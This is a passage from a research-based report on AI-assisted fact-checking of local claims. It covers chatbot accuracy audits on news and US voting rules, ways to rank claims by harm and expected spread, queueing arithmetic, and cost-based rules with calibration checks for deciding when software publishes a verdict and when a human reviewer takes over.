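Publishers' blocking of chatbots also seems to matter. Grok linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, but Claude never did. Suzgun and colleagues think the BBC's restrictions on crawlers explain much of the difference. Claude still got 90.4% right because other outlets had published the same facts. If only one newspaper covered a council meeting in Millford, a chatbot that could not open that newspaper's website would have no other report to find.

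For this reason the audit probably overstates how well chatbots would do on local claims, and the researchers describe the BBC as a favourable case. The multiple-choice format also helped the chatbots, whereas people who send in a claim do not supply five possible answers. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

### Questions with a false detail

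People asking about an event often get a detail wrong, such as the date or an official's name. To test how such errors affect chatbots, Suzgun and colleagues asked four of them 100 questions about US and Canadian news, each with one fact altered. The questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One asked how much of Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave 53% but attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The options included 53%, so a chatbot that only looked for the number would choose it.

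The four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on unaltered questions. The table shows how often each one pointed out the false detail in the altered question and how often its final answer was correct.

| Chatbot | Pointed out the false detail | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing, which would score about 17%. Claude flagged 78 false details but gave only 46 correct answers, so on at least 32 questions it flagged the false detail and still answered incorrectly. Grok gave at least 11 correct answers without flagging a false detail. An operator who stores only the final answer would lose Claude's warnings, which a reviewer could have used.

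The researchers regard these results as suggestive, because they tried only one method of altering questions and real users make other mistakes. They also ran the test in English, using stories from a major broadcaster. The risk may be greater with local claims, since fewer pages could contradict a false detail. It probably helps to check separately whether an event happened before asking a model for details about it.

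### Rules that change at a border

Substitution can also happen within one language and one country. In autumn 2026, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* presented the first results of a chatbot benchmark. Full Fact staff had asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots gave the rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Some also presented outdated policies or figures as current.

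Such an answer can be accurate for most of the population, which makes the error easy to miss. A reviewer in London might approve it from experience. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how common the problem is across public life, but asking them daily shows something larger one-off tests can't, which is whether a chatbot that answers correctly today will do so again tomorrow. Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies.

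The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, ran a much larger test, CitizenQuery-UK, which compares models' answers to over 22,000 computer-generated questions with the government's guidance on gov.uk. Qwen3-32B told an imaginary pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. Other errors were about when a rule applies rather than where. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, answered that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order.

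The models were generally accurate, but each had a "long tail" of answers that were badly wrong. Accuracy fell when the researchers made them answer more briefly, which the Open Data Institute takes as a sign that the models do not prioritise gov.uk. Another possible explanation is that short answers leave out exceptions, which would be a problem for any system that reduces a local rule to a one-line verdict. The test is also limited because gov.uk is a national website, and checking a claim about one council's rubbish collection would require that council's page.

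### What chatbots told American voters

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, several groups tested the information chatbots gave voters. Such a test is demanding in the United States because each state sets its own voting rules and counties administer many of them.

The most informative study on state rules is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, they asked six models with web search questions about ten states, in English and Spanish. Of the 900 English answers to ordinary voter questions, 29% were flawed: about 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, and the other four models between 61% and 66%.

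Four questions, all about state rules, produced outdated or wrong answers at least seven times out of twelve. One asked whether an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline to report a change of address could still vote, and the models often gave wrong instructions about which polling place to use. The other three involved rules that had recently changed:

| State | Common wrong answer | Rule at the time of the test |
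|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | A wrong or missing date on the envelope is enough to invalidate a postal ballot | A date error alone cannot invalidate the ballot |
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after the election to resolve a signature mismatch | Voters have five calendar days |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness |

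Someone could lose their vote because of the Arizona error, even though it looks trivial. After an election on Tuesday 3 November, the old deadline would fall on 10 November and the correct one on 8 November.

De la Fuente and colleagues also suggest a way to tell whether errors come from the source or the model. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of answers fully right and the scores were fairly close together, which suggests that current information was hard for all of them to find. In Ohio, the scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was evidently available and some models used it much better than others. An operator could run the same comparison on a sample of local claims. Changing models might help in a place like Ohio, but in one like Arizona someone would first have to supply the missing source.

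How people phrase a question also affects the answer. Utah asks postal voters to write four identification digits on their ballots, but officials can verify the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, the digits came up nine times and the signature check only four. It therefore seems safer to ask a model about a specific rule than to rely on a general answer to include the exception.

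In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, mostly because the answers left things out. But when asked leading questions based on false or misleading claims, the models refuted the claims 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. Journalists had already covered many of these controversies extensively, and De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for new or very local falsehoods that nobody has fact-checked.

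States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reported better results. The nonprofit found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025, but none in January and February 2026. But it asked simpler questions, such as how to register and when the election is, and the second round covered only three states. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue had picked states with recent changes, lawsuits or disputes. Both results make sense if chatbots have become good at basic facts that many websites repeat but remain weaker on exceptions and recent amendments. Even in the second round, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

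In a later and larger project, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample from seven platforms were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, according to Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the findings. The platforms cited local and regional outlets more often (17% of all citations) than national ones (10.8%), but the project followed 63 closely contested races, which local reporters had strong reason to cover.

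Errors at the level of counties and addresses appear most clearly in a Washington Post test. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, describe asking six chatbots for guides to the ballot at an address in every US county. In 48% of more than 3,000 guides, the chatbot did not name the voter's congressional district. When it did, it was wrong 22% of the time. Together these figures mean that only about 41% of guides named the right district. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but mainly because they usually named no district at all. (Some other mistakes had nothing to do with local rules, such as a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.)

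One of these errors shows that using a source with a local focus does not always prevent mistakes. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on myvotega.com, a website about voting in Georgia that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The owner told the Post that it was a small test site and that he was "just a guy with a laptop". A system that favoured pages only for being about the right place would have ranked this site highly. It also needs to check whether a page comes from the body responsible for the information, in this case the state or county election office.

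### Facts that no web search can settle

Better search would fix many of the errors above, because the right page existed. Some local claims have no such page. If a resident claims that a councillor insulted a neighbour at an unrecorded meeting, the evidence is what the people in the room remember. Minutes often list decisions without the remarks that led to them. Finding nothing in a search isn't evidence that the insult didn't happen, because nobody would expect to find a page about it even if it did.

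A county website may list road closures, but if a fallen tree blocked a road ten minutes ago, the site will still show the road as open. That is the road's correct official status, but drivers can't get through. To check whether the road is passable right now, someone has to look at it, in person or through a camera. The same is true of claims that a shop has run out of bottled water or that the queue at a polling station is two hours long.

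Sometimes a database has the answer, but the question lacks a detail needed to look it up, such as a voter's address when the question is about their polling place. Chatbots handle this case fairly well. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place, but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions. It can evidently direct people elsewhere when it lacks the information to answer. With the Arizona deadline, a model has an old page that seems to answer the question, so nothing prompts it to refer the voter elsewhere.

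Paper records are the easiest of these cases, because a reviewer can ask an archivist for the file on Millford's bridge. But the reviewer, like the automated check, may be unable to establish what happened at the council meeting. If attendees disagree and nobody made a recording, the final verdict may have to be "not enough evidence."

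## Choosing which claims people check first

When reviewers are already busy, a small rise in the number of claims can cause a long delay. Suppose one reviewer can finish two claims an hour. If 1.5 claims arrive each hour, a claim takes an average of two hours from arrival to finished check. If 1.9 arrive, it takes ten hours, even though the reviewer can still check claims faster than they arrive.

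### How a queue builds up

These figures come from the simplest standard model of a queue. The average time in the system is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the service rate (claims the reviewer can finish per hour) and λ is the arrival rate. With μ = 2, W is 1/0.5 = 2 hours when λ is 1.5, and 1/0.1 = 10 hours when λ is 1.9. Multiplying W by the arrival rate gives the average number of claims in the system, which rises from 3 to 19.

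The model assumes that a single reviewer works without breaks, that claims arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that every claim stays in the queue until it is checked. Many checks are quick, but a few take very long. Real queues violate most of these assumptions. Rumours tend to arrive in bursts and reviewers go home at night, so actual delays will often be longer than the model predicts.

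The formula also holds only when λ is smaller than μ, and a breaking event can reverse that within minutes. If six claims an hour arrive for three hours, the backlog grows by four an hour, adding 12 claims to whatever was already waiting. When arrivals fall back to 1.5 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only half a claim an hour, so the reviewer needs about a day to clear those 12. In a first-come, first-served queue, a claim that arrives at the end of the burst waits about six hours or more, and by then a check may have little effect on a false story.

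Changing the order doesn't let people check more claims, but it can shorten the wait for the ones that matter most. If a random tenth of the claims in the queue with 1.9 arrivals an hour go to the front, without interrupting a check already under way, they take about one hour on average instead of ten, and the rest take about eleven. This is worthwhile if the system can recognise the urgent tenth. It can try to do so from a claim's likely harm, its expected spread, the number of people asking about it, and whether someone has already checked it.

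### Likely harm

For *Misinformation as a harm*, Sehat et al. (2023) interviewed 23 fact-checkers around the world about what makes a claim urgent. The fact-checkers often cited a claim's potential to hurt people, and the researchers turned their answers into a five-part questionnaire for comparing claims. A structure like this is useful because editors may disagree about what to check. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) describes that judgement as "multi-faceted, subjective, and even personal".

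Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, sets out a more explicit procedure, based on a study of 250 inaccurate or misleading claims. It counts only verifiable injuries to someone's interests, such as illness, violence or damage to a business. A false belief or a moment of anger is not enough. Earlier research must show that similar claims have caused such harm before, and the fact-checker then works through three questions:

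1. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantially false understanding? A report that gets the model of a crashed plane wrong usually would not.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question? One believer can attack a restaurant, but it takes thousands to change an election result.
3. Can those people act on the belief, and do they have a motive to, either now or after hearing similar claims repeatedly?

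The second question has exceptions. For example, a false accusation can damage a traumatised person's health even if nobody believes it.

The table applies the questions to two invented claims. Three million people have seen the first, and 200 members of a Millford residents' group have seen the second. Millford's water company has told residents to boil their tap water because of contamination.

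| Question | "The prime minister took 40 suitcases to a two-day summit" | "Millford's boil-water notice is over" |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially false understanding? | Yes, if there were four suitcases | Yes, if the notice is still in force |
| Enough believers? | Probably not: a political effect needs many thousands, and most replies are jokes | Probably: one household is enough |
| Ability and motive to act? | Little for now, with no election due for three years | Yes: residents drink the water and are tired of boiling it |

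The Millford claim should be checked first, although the suitcase claim has 15,000 times the audience. The suitcase claim might still matter if it were one of many similar stories that gradually changed how people vote. The model treats such cumulative harm separately from immediate harm.

The model is hard to use for triage partly because its first question relies on evidence from a fact-check that hasn't been done yet. An editor can only ask how much harm the claim would do if it were false. If there is little evidence of what people believe, Cunliffe-Jones suggests considering how plausible the claim is, how easy it is to take in, whether it fits a familiar story, how strongly it affects people emotionally and how credible its source seems.

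*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to 112 items possibly made or altered with AI, which Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. Only 46 had a substantial potential for specific harm. Of the other 66, 17 were only narrowly inaccurate, 19 were about something inconsequential, 24 had too few believers, and 6 had an audience that lacked the means or motive to act. Most items with at least a million views were among these 66. For example, a fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had over 1.8 million views, but viewers overwhelmingly recognised it as fake.

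A claim can also do great harm with a tiny audience. In 2000, very few South Africans had heard the false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy because of it.

These results suggest that view counts are a poor substitute for a judgement of harm. They don't show that the model predicts harm accurately, because the researchers assessed whether the conditions for harm existed, not whether harm occurred. The model's developer also led the study. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different users to apply the model consistently, and wants independent researchers to compare its forecasts with real outcomes.

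Software can roughly make this assessment. According to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, Full Fact's system can rank claims by likely harm, based on how wrong they are, how believable they sound and how likely they are to make people act. The system would probably need local information to do this well for Millford, because the text of the post doesn't say that the tap water is contaminated.

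### Expected spread

A claim's future audience matters more to a reviewer than its current one, because a check can't prevent exposure that has already happened. In *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a post's later spread from its first 30 minutes. They used FibVID, a dataset of 1,774 cascades, each made up of a tweet and its retweets, covering 295 claims. They trained their models on 1,422 cascades and tested them on the other 352, which concerned different claims.

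The simplest model used only the number of posts in the cascade after 30 minutes. The researchers then added two measures of how the cascade had developed. One was how evenly its posts were distributed across generations, where the original tweet is the first generation, its direct retweets are the second, and so on. The other was how evenly the retweets were distributed over time. Both use Shannon entropy,

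H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of posts in generation k, or the share of retweets in the kth five-minute interval. For example, an original tweet with 15 direct retweets has an entropy across generations of 0.34. If the 15 retweets are instead divided equally among three generations, it is 1.82. A simple count treats these two cascades as identical.

Adding both measures raised the explained variance (R²) from 0.307 to 0.323, where 0 means a model does no better than always predicting the average and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Among the 97 test cascades with at least 15 posts after half an hour, R² rose from 0.248 to 0.395.

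The second improvement, if real, is large enough to be useful. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.03 to 0.31 among the active cascades and from −0.006 to 0.044 overall. Both include zero, so the added measures may not help on new claims. Even the better model left about 60% of the variance among active cascades unexplained. It also forecasts recorded retweets on one platform, so it may be of little use for predicting how a rumour will spread through a town's Facebook group. It seems reasonable to use such a forecast to choose between two similarly harmful claims, but not to dismiss a dangerous claim because it is spreading slowly.

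The same researchers tested whether early replies show if a claim is true. They took 563 Twitter threads about rumours during six news events and had a language model label the first 15 replies to each, for example by emotion and by whether the reply supported the claim. They then trained a classifier on these labels and tested it on events it had not been trained on. Its AUC was 0.538, which means it would score a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Angry or doubtful replies are therefore not a good reason to move a claim up the queue.

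### Public requests

Requests show which claims people are unsure about. Tip lines collect these requests directly, and X uses readers' requests to direct Community Notes writers to particular posts. Wack and Warren studied another source, requests to Grok. Of the 29,294 posts in their main analysis, 84.4% had no Community Note, published or unpublished, so requests can bring up material that other systems have missed.

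But people often ask about things that are true. Grok rated slightly more of these posts true than false. It makes mistakes, though in a sample, a second AI system agreed with 84% of its "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. If the proportion is roughly right, fact-checkers who work from a queue of requests will confirm many claims. These confirmations can be valuable, since a resident who wrongly doubts a flood warning may be in more danger than one who believes a silly rumour. An organisation that publishes only refutations would leave much of this work unpublished.

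Some requests aren't sincere. A language model classified 24.4% of the queries to Grok as rhetorical or containing no question. A group could also send hundreds of requests to push a claim up the queue, so counting the different people who ask is safer than counting messages.

### Claims that repeat an earlier one

Claim matching can shorten the queue by removing claims that already have an answer, and even modest success greatly reduces delays when the reviewer is already near capacity. Suppose that 1.9 claims arrive each hour and software correctly handles a quarter of them as repeats without using any of the reviewer's time. The reviewer then receives 1.425 claims an hour, and the average time a claim spends in the system falls from ten hours to about 1 hour 45 minutes.

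The database the software searches can be very large. *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a competition based on over 200,000 fact-checks in nearly 40 languages. After the software ranks the fact-checks by similarity to a post, a second model can check whether each top result actually answers the post.

Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, tested six language models on that second task, using 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checks. The average F1 was 67% when the post and fact-check were in the same language and 61% when they were in different languages. In a separate test of the ranking step, some fact-checks came up for far more posts than others. This inflated the results for popular claims and under-represented less common ones, which are likely to include rumours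 about a single town.

Place names also make matching harder. A matcher has to distinguish Millford from Milford, but it also has to recognise a hoax that moves from town to town, like the "found" child in Alabama, West Virginia and Georgia. One solution is to search both with and without the place names, and to show a reviewer any match that appears only without them.

A good match also makes language models' verdicts much more accurate. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models' ratings of the same 6,137 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Without search or other help, the standard models had an F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six labels. Giving the models summaries of the most similar PolitiFact articles raised F1 by an average of 233% across models, equivalent to going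 from 0.25 to 0.83, and the best model reached 0.90.

Web search helped less consistently. It raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.50, and adding the summaries raised it by another 0.16, but Gemini did worse with search. These models are now old, and current ones may need less help.

The method does little for a new claim because it relies on an existing fact-check. The database included PolitiFact's own article on the claim being tested, and each summary ended with the official verdict. The right summary was among the top three results for 96% of claims. The experiment therefore mainly measured whether models could find and apply a verdict a person had already reached. DeVerna and colleagues note that they did not test breaking news.

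Earlier fact-checks can still save a reviewer some time on a new rumour about Millford's bridge. For instance, the reviewer can look up which county engineer answered questions about the last rumour.

### Why small places wait longest

A town of 8,000 people can't generate a million views or thousands of requests on its own, so a queue that ranks claims by raw numbers will nearly always put Millford's near the bottom. Human editors also tend to give local claims lower priority. Full Fact (2025) explains in *How does the Full Fact team choose what to fact check?* that it is more likely to cover a false claim by the prime minister on national radio than one by a councillor on local radio, though it would like to cover both. This is sensible for a national charity with few staff, but if every organisation follows the same rule, nobody will check the councillor's claim.

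Software can contain the same preference in its instructions. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, V and Setty (2026) used a prompt that instructs a model to rate "society-level" claims very high, "localized" claims medium, and "isolated incidents" and hearsay low. The first report of a collapsed bridge is an isolated incident and hearsay. A model that follows this prompt correctly would rate it low, so a more capable model wouldn't solve the problem.

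The same paper describes a method that might help. The system finds the most similar claims that people have already labelled as worth checking (1) or not (0), subtracts the model's average score for them from their average label, and adds the difference to the new claim's score. Suppose the model gives the bridge claim 0.30, and editors marked four of the five most similar claims as worth checking, so the average label is 0.80. If the model's average score for those five was 0.35, the correction is 0.45 and the bridge claim's score rises to 0.75.

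This raised one small model's F1 from 0.57 to 0.76 on statements from the 2016 US presidential debates, but presidential debates contain few claims about a single town. The correction can help Millford only if editors have labelled enough local claims, and they may have labelled few because the queue seldom showed them any. The database for claim matching will have the same gap.

An operator could divide a claim's audience by the number of people it affects. If 2,000 people in Millford have seen a claim about their water, it has reached a quarter of the town, while a national claim with three million views in a country of 60 million has reached at most 5% of the population. This ratio is erratic for very small groups, so it works better as a reason to look at a claim than as an automatic ranking.

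Reserving some capacity protects local claims more firmly. A reviewer who finishes 16 claims in an eight-hour day could keep two places for local claims and release them if none arrive. Without such a rule, a major event that produces two urgent national claims an hour would take up all of the reviewer's time, leaving none for local claims. Claims involving immediate physical danger could bypass the ranking. Quickly checking a few randomly chosen low-ranked claims would also be useful, since otherwise nobody would learn what the ranking misses.

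Gupta and colleagues warn that ranking claims can concentrate scrutiny on particular communities. They recommend comparing error rates between groups and recording when reviewers override the software. They add that a claim's absence from the queue is no evidence that it is true or harmless.

Local newsrooms can ease the problem by running their own queues, where a claim about the town's bridge doesn't compete with one about the prime minister. Ryan reports that new fact-checking projects have also started in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan. A town with no newsroom still depends on a larger organisation to set aside capacity for checking its claims.

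## Deciding when the machine answers and when a person must

Software can usually draft a verdict within minutes. The operator can publish that draft or hand the claim to a reviewer, who is slower and costs money but may catch a mistake. The better choice depends on how likely the draft is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong verdict would cause, and how much harm a delay would cause.

### The handover rule

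Let p be the probability that the software's verdict is right, and L the loss from publishing a wrong one. Publishing without review has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Handing the claim over costs r for the review and d for the harm done while people wait. Reviewers also make mistakes, so if their error rate is e, handing over carries a further expected loss of eL. The software should answer alone only if

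(1 − p)L < r + d + eL

which rearranges to

p > 1 − e − (r + d)/L

Suppose that a wrong verdict on Millford's bridge would cause a loss of 2,000, a review adds a loss of 40, the wait adds 60 and the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time. (These figures are invented, and the unit doesn't matter.) The threshold for p, the probability that the machine's verdict is right, is then 1 − 0.03 − 100/2,000 = 0.92. If p is 0.90, the expected loss is 200 from publishing the machine's verdict and 160 from handing the claim to a reviewer, so a reviewer should take it.

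The loss often depends on which mistake the software makes. If it wrongly announces that Millford's boil-water notice is over, people drink contaminated water, whereas if it wrongly announces that the notice is still in force, they boil water unnecessarily. With L at 20,000 for the first mistake and 500 for the second, and the other figures unchanged, the thresholds are 0.965 and 0.77. An operator can therefore set a stricter threshold for one verdict than for its opposite.

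However large L becomes, the threshold never rises above 1 − e, because a reviewer's mistake does as much damage as the software's. By this logic, if reviewers are right 97% of the time, software that is right 98% of the time should answer alone on even the gravest claims. Full Fact's policy of never asking a model whether a claim is true is much stricter. One good reason for such caution is that the operator can only estimate p, and the estimate may be badly wrong.

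### Why urgency makes the decision harder

The harm from waiting, d, grows with the length of the wait. In the earlier queue example, the average waits were two hours and ten hours. If a false claim does 30 units of harm an hour, d rises from 60 for the shorter wait to 300 for the longer one, and the threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.80. So a busier queue alone would let the software publish verdicts that it would have had to hand to a person on a quiet day.

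The arithmetic is correct, but delay tends to do most harm in an emergency, when evidence is scarce and the first reports may be false. The rule therefore lowers the standard when the software's confidence is least reliable. Suppose the software reaches a verdict with 85% confidence. That figure is accurate for old claims, but such verdicts are right only 60% of the time for events less than an hour old. With d at 300, the rule would let the software publish a verdict on one of these recent events at a true expected loss of 800, compared with 400 for handing the claim to a person.

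Reviewers probably also do worse on fresh claims, so their error rate e may be higher than 0.03. But even if e were 0.20, handing over to them would cost 740, which is still less than 800.

### Adding a "not yet verified" label

A third option is to publish a "not yet verified" label at once and then send the claim to a human reviewer, so people have some information while they wait. Suppose the label cuts the harm of waiting from 300 to 120, because some people delay sharing the claim and some drivers take another road as a precaution.

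The label can also do harm, because it casts doubt on true claims as well as false ones. A resident who sees it on a genuine evacuation order may stay at home. If that harm is set at 30, the total for handing over with a label is 30 + 40 + 120 + 60 = 250, compared with 400 without one. The software should now answer alone only if p is above 0.875. Urgency had lowered this threshold, and the label raises it part of the way back.

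A label is worth adding whenever it prevents more harm than it causes. It may do more harm than good on an apparent official warning, where doubt is dangerous, so someone should first call the authority that supposedly issued the warning. The label will also help less if readers see it so often that they stop noticing it. Someone has to remove it once the evidence arrives, or it becomes misleading.

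### Calibration and the share of claims answered

Calibration is how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and about 70% of the time when it reports 70%. To measure this, an operator can group past claims into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

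ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |aₖ − cₖ|

where band k contains nₖ of the N claims, aₖ is the share of them that the system got right, and cₖ is its average confidence.

A system needs higher confidence for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, as well as a low calibration error. If it is right on 84% of claims and reports 84% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't tell which claims to hand to a person.

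When it is, the operator can lower the error rate among the claims the software answers by having it answer a smaller share of them. The table shows this tradeoff for 1,000 invented claims.

| Lowest confidence at which the software answers | Claims answered | Wrong verdicts | Error rate among all answered | Error rate among claims added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 2% |
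| 0.90 | 500 | 22 | 4.4% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 52 | 7.4% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 900 | 112 | 12.4% | 30% |
| No minimum | 1,000 | 162 | 16.2% | 50% |

With the original costs, a review is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 8%. The last column is the one to use when choosing a threshold, because the overall error rate can be below 8% even when some of the claims should be reviewed. With a cut-off of 0.80, the overall error rate is 7.4%, but the 200 claims with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90 are wrong 15% of the time. Publishing them has an expected loss of 300 each, compared with 160 for handing them over, so the lower cut-off would waste 28,000 in total.

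### Why a threshold tuned on old claims may fail

These error rates apply only to claims similar to the ones used to measure them. Old claims tend to be easier, because later reporting has settled them and the answer may be in the model's training data. Confidence can also depend on signals that become unreliable during a new event. Agreement among twenty web pages may be good evidence about an old claim, but an hour after an accident all twenty may be repeating the same mistaken post.

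In *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2025), seven earlier fake-news detectors were right on 84–90% of stories in GossipCop, a dataset from 2017, but on only 49–57% of stories from June 2024 to September 2025.

The fall is partly due to the mix of stories. About 80% of GossipCop stories are real, compared with 56% of the newer set, so a program that always answered "real" would score those percentages. The detectors did modestly better than such a program on the old news and barely better on the new. The newer fakes were also of a different kind, because the researchers made them by having a language model alter genuine reports. The age of the stories may therefore explain only part of the decline.

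*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it kept the claims and the model the same and changed only the evidence. It used 293 claims from three test sets, two based on Wikipedia and one, AVeriTeC, made up of real-world claims. The software first searched small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used, then either 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for each real-world claim, a large archive of web pages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower in the larger searches, depending on the test set.

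Nearly all of the loss on the Wikipedia claims came from those that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The system got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collections but only 14 with the full one. For 39 of them, the small collection contained nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. The full collection did contain related pages, and the model usually gave a firm verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether those pages justified the verdicts. If they didn't, the model was making the same mistake as software that uses a national average to judge Millford's budget for salting roads. An operator who had tested only the small collections would have concluded that the system was good at abstaining.

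The verdicts also varied from run to run. When the researchers repeated the test with the small collections, the model changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims, even though the input for each claim was the same as before. A claim close to the threshold might therefore go to a reviewer on one run and straight to publication on the next.

It makes sense to set separate thresholds for fresh claims, using the confidence the software reported when those claims were fresh. Until an operator has enough of these claims to estimate the error rate, it is safer to send them all to a person.

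### Judging the evidence before the claim

Software can also assess whether it has enough evidence before it decides how to reach a verdict. EASE, the system that Wei and colleagues presented in October 2025, works in this order:

1. A language model searches the web in up to three rounds and summarises what it finds.
2. A second model judges whether the sources are credible, agree with one another and give enough detail. If so, a classifier decides whether the story is real or fake from the evidence.
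3. If the evidence is insufficient, EASE discards it and has a language model reason from general knowledge. Another model judges whether that reasoning is reliable enough to use.
4. If the reasoning is unreliable too, EASE decides from the emotional tone of the text.

The researchers tested EASE on their 3,487 recent stories, hiding each story's original source from the search. In a sample of 100, they found no reliable evidence for 37, about twice the share in older datasets. EASE was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 69.8% for DEFAME, the next best system. Training the models that judge evidence and reasoning seems to have mattered a great deal, since accuracy was 66.9% without it.

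EASE never abstains, and the comparison penalised systems that do by counting every "not enough information" answer as "fake". DEFAME gave that answer for 45.6% of the stories, and two other systems gave it for 49.6% and 33.0%.

If the test used the dataset's full mix of 1,963 real and 1,524 fake stories, the published scores imply that EASE accepted about 25% of the fake stories as real, while DEFAME accepted about 7%. By the same calculation, roughly 90% of DEFAME's recorded errors were real stories that it rejected or left open. If reviewers are available for the open cases, DEFAME could be the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

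EASE's use of tone is its weakest part for breaking news. One post described a "terrifying" power cut in Barcelona. The search found only an earlier power cut, and general knowledge could not settle the question, so EASE classified the post as fake based on its emotional language. That matched the researchers' label, but someone in a real blackout might write the same way. EASE also accepted a false claim about climate change and hurricanes that was written in a calm tone.

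Without the tone step, accuracy on recent stories fell to 65.9%, so tone helped in this test. But the language model that made the fakes sometimes changed their writing style, which may have made them easier to recognise. An operator could keep the check for sufficient evidence and pass the claims that fail it to a person, instead of judging them by tone.

*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one 8-billion-parameter model to choose at each step whether to search, open a page or stop with a verdict, which can be "not enough information". The model can use only pages dated no later than the claim and cannot use fact-checking sites. It averaged 70.4% accuracy across six test sets, the highest of the systems compared.

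But its training may not have taught it enough about abstaining. Of the 4,361 worked examples in the first stage, only 282 ended in "not enough information". In the second stage, the main reward was 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other, so a false verdict and a needless abstention both earned 0. With the costs used above, a false verdict would cost 2,000, while a needless abstention would cost about 160 if a reviewer then took the claim.

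### Abstaining when the evidence is there

Pavlíček and colleagues also traced where in the system each error arose. After retrieval, a 9-billion-parameter model they call the judge reads the selected passages and gives a verdict. Validation rules then change the verdict to "not enough information" if the judge has not supported it properly.

With the small collections, the system made 62 errors on claims for which annotators had identified evidence. In 56 of these cases, the judge had received all of that evidence. Four others were technical failures, and in the remaining two the system had dropped some of the evidence when selecting passages.

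In 33 of the 56 cases, the annotators had labeled the claim supported or refuted, but the system did not reach a verdict. The judge itself abstained on 15 of these. In one, a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, and the judge did not conclude that it was not a horror film, which is arguably fair because a film can be both. In other cases, it did not divide two stated numbers to check a percentage, or did not classify a story as false when the evidence traced it to a satirical website.

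In the remaining 18 cases, the judge gave a firm verdict and a rule overturned it. One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The judge correctly refuted this in its written reasoning but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A rule detected the contradiction but could only change the verdict to "not enough information".

Another rule required extra proof for claims about what someone had said, and used a list of words to recognise such claims. It treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as one because "states" can be a verb. Together, the rules reduced correct verdicts on the 100 real-world claims from 71 to 65, one fewer than always answering "refuted" would have scored.

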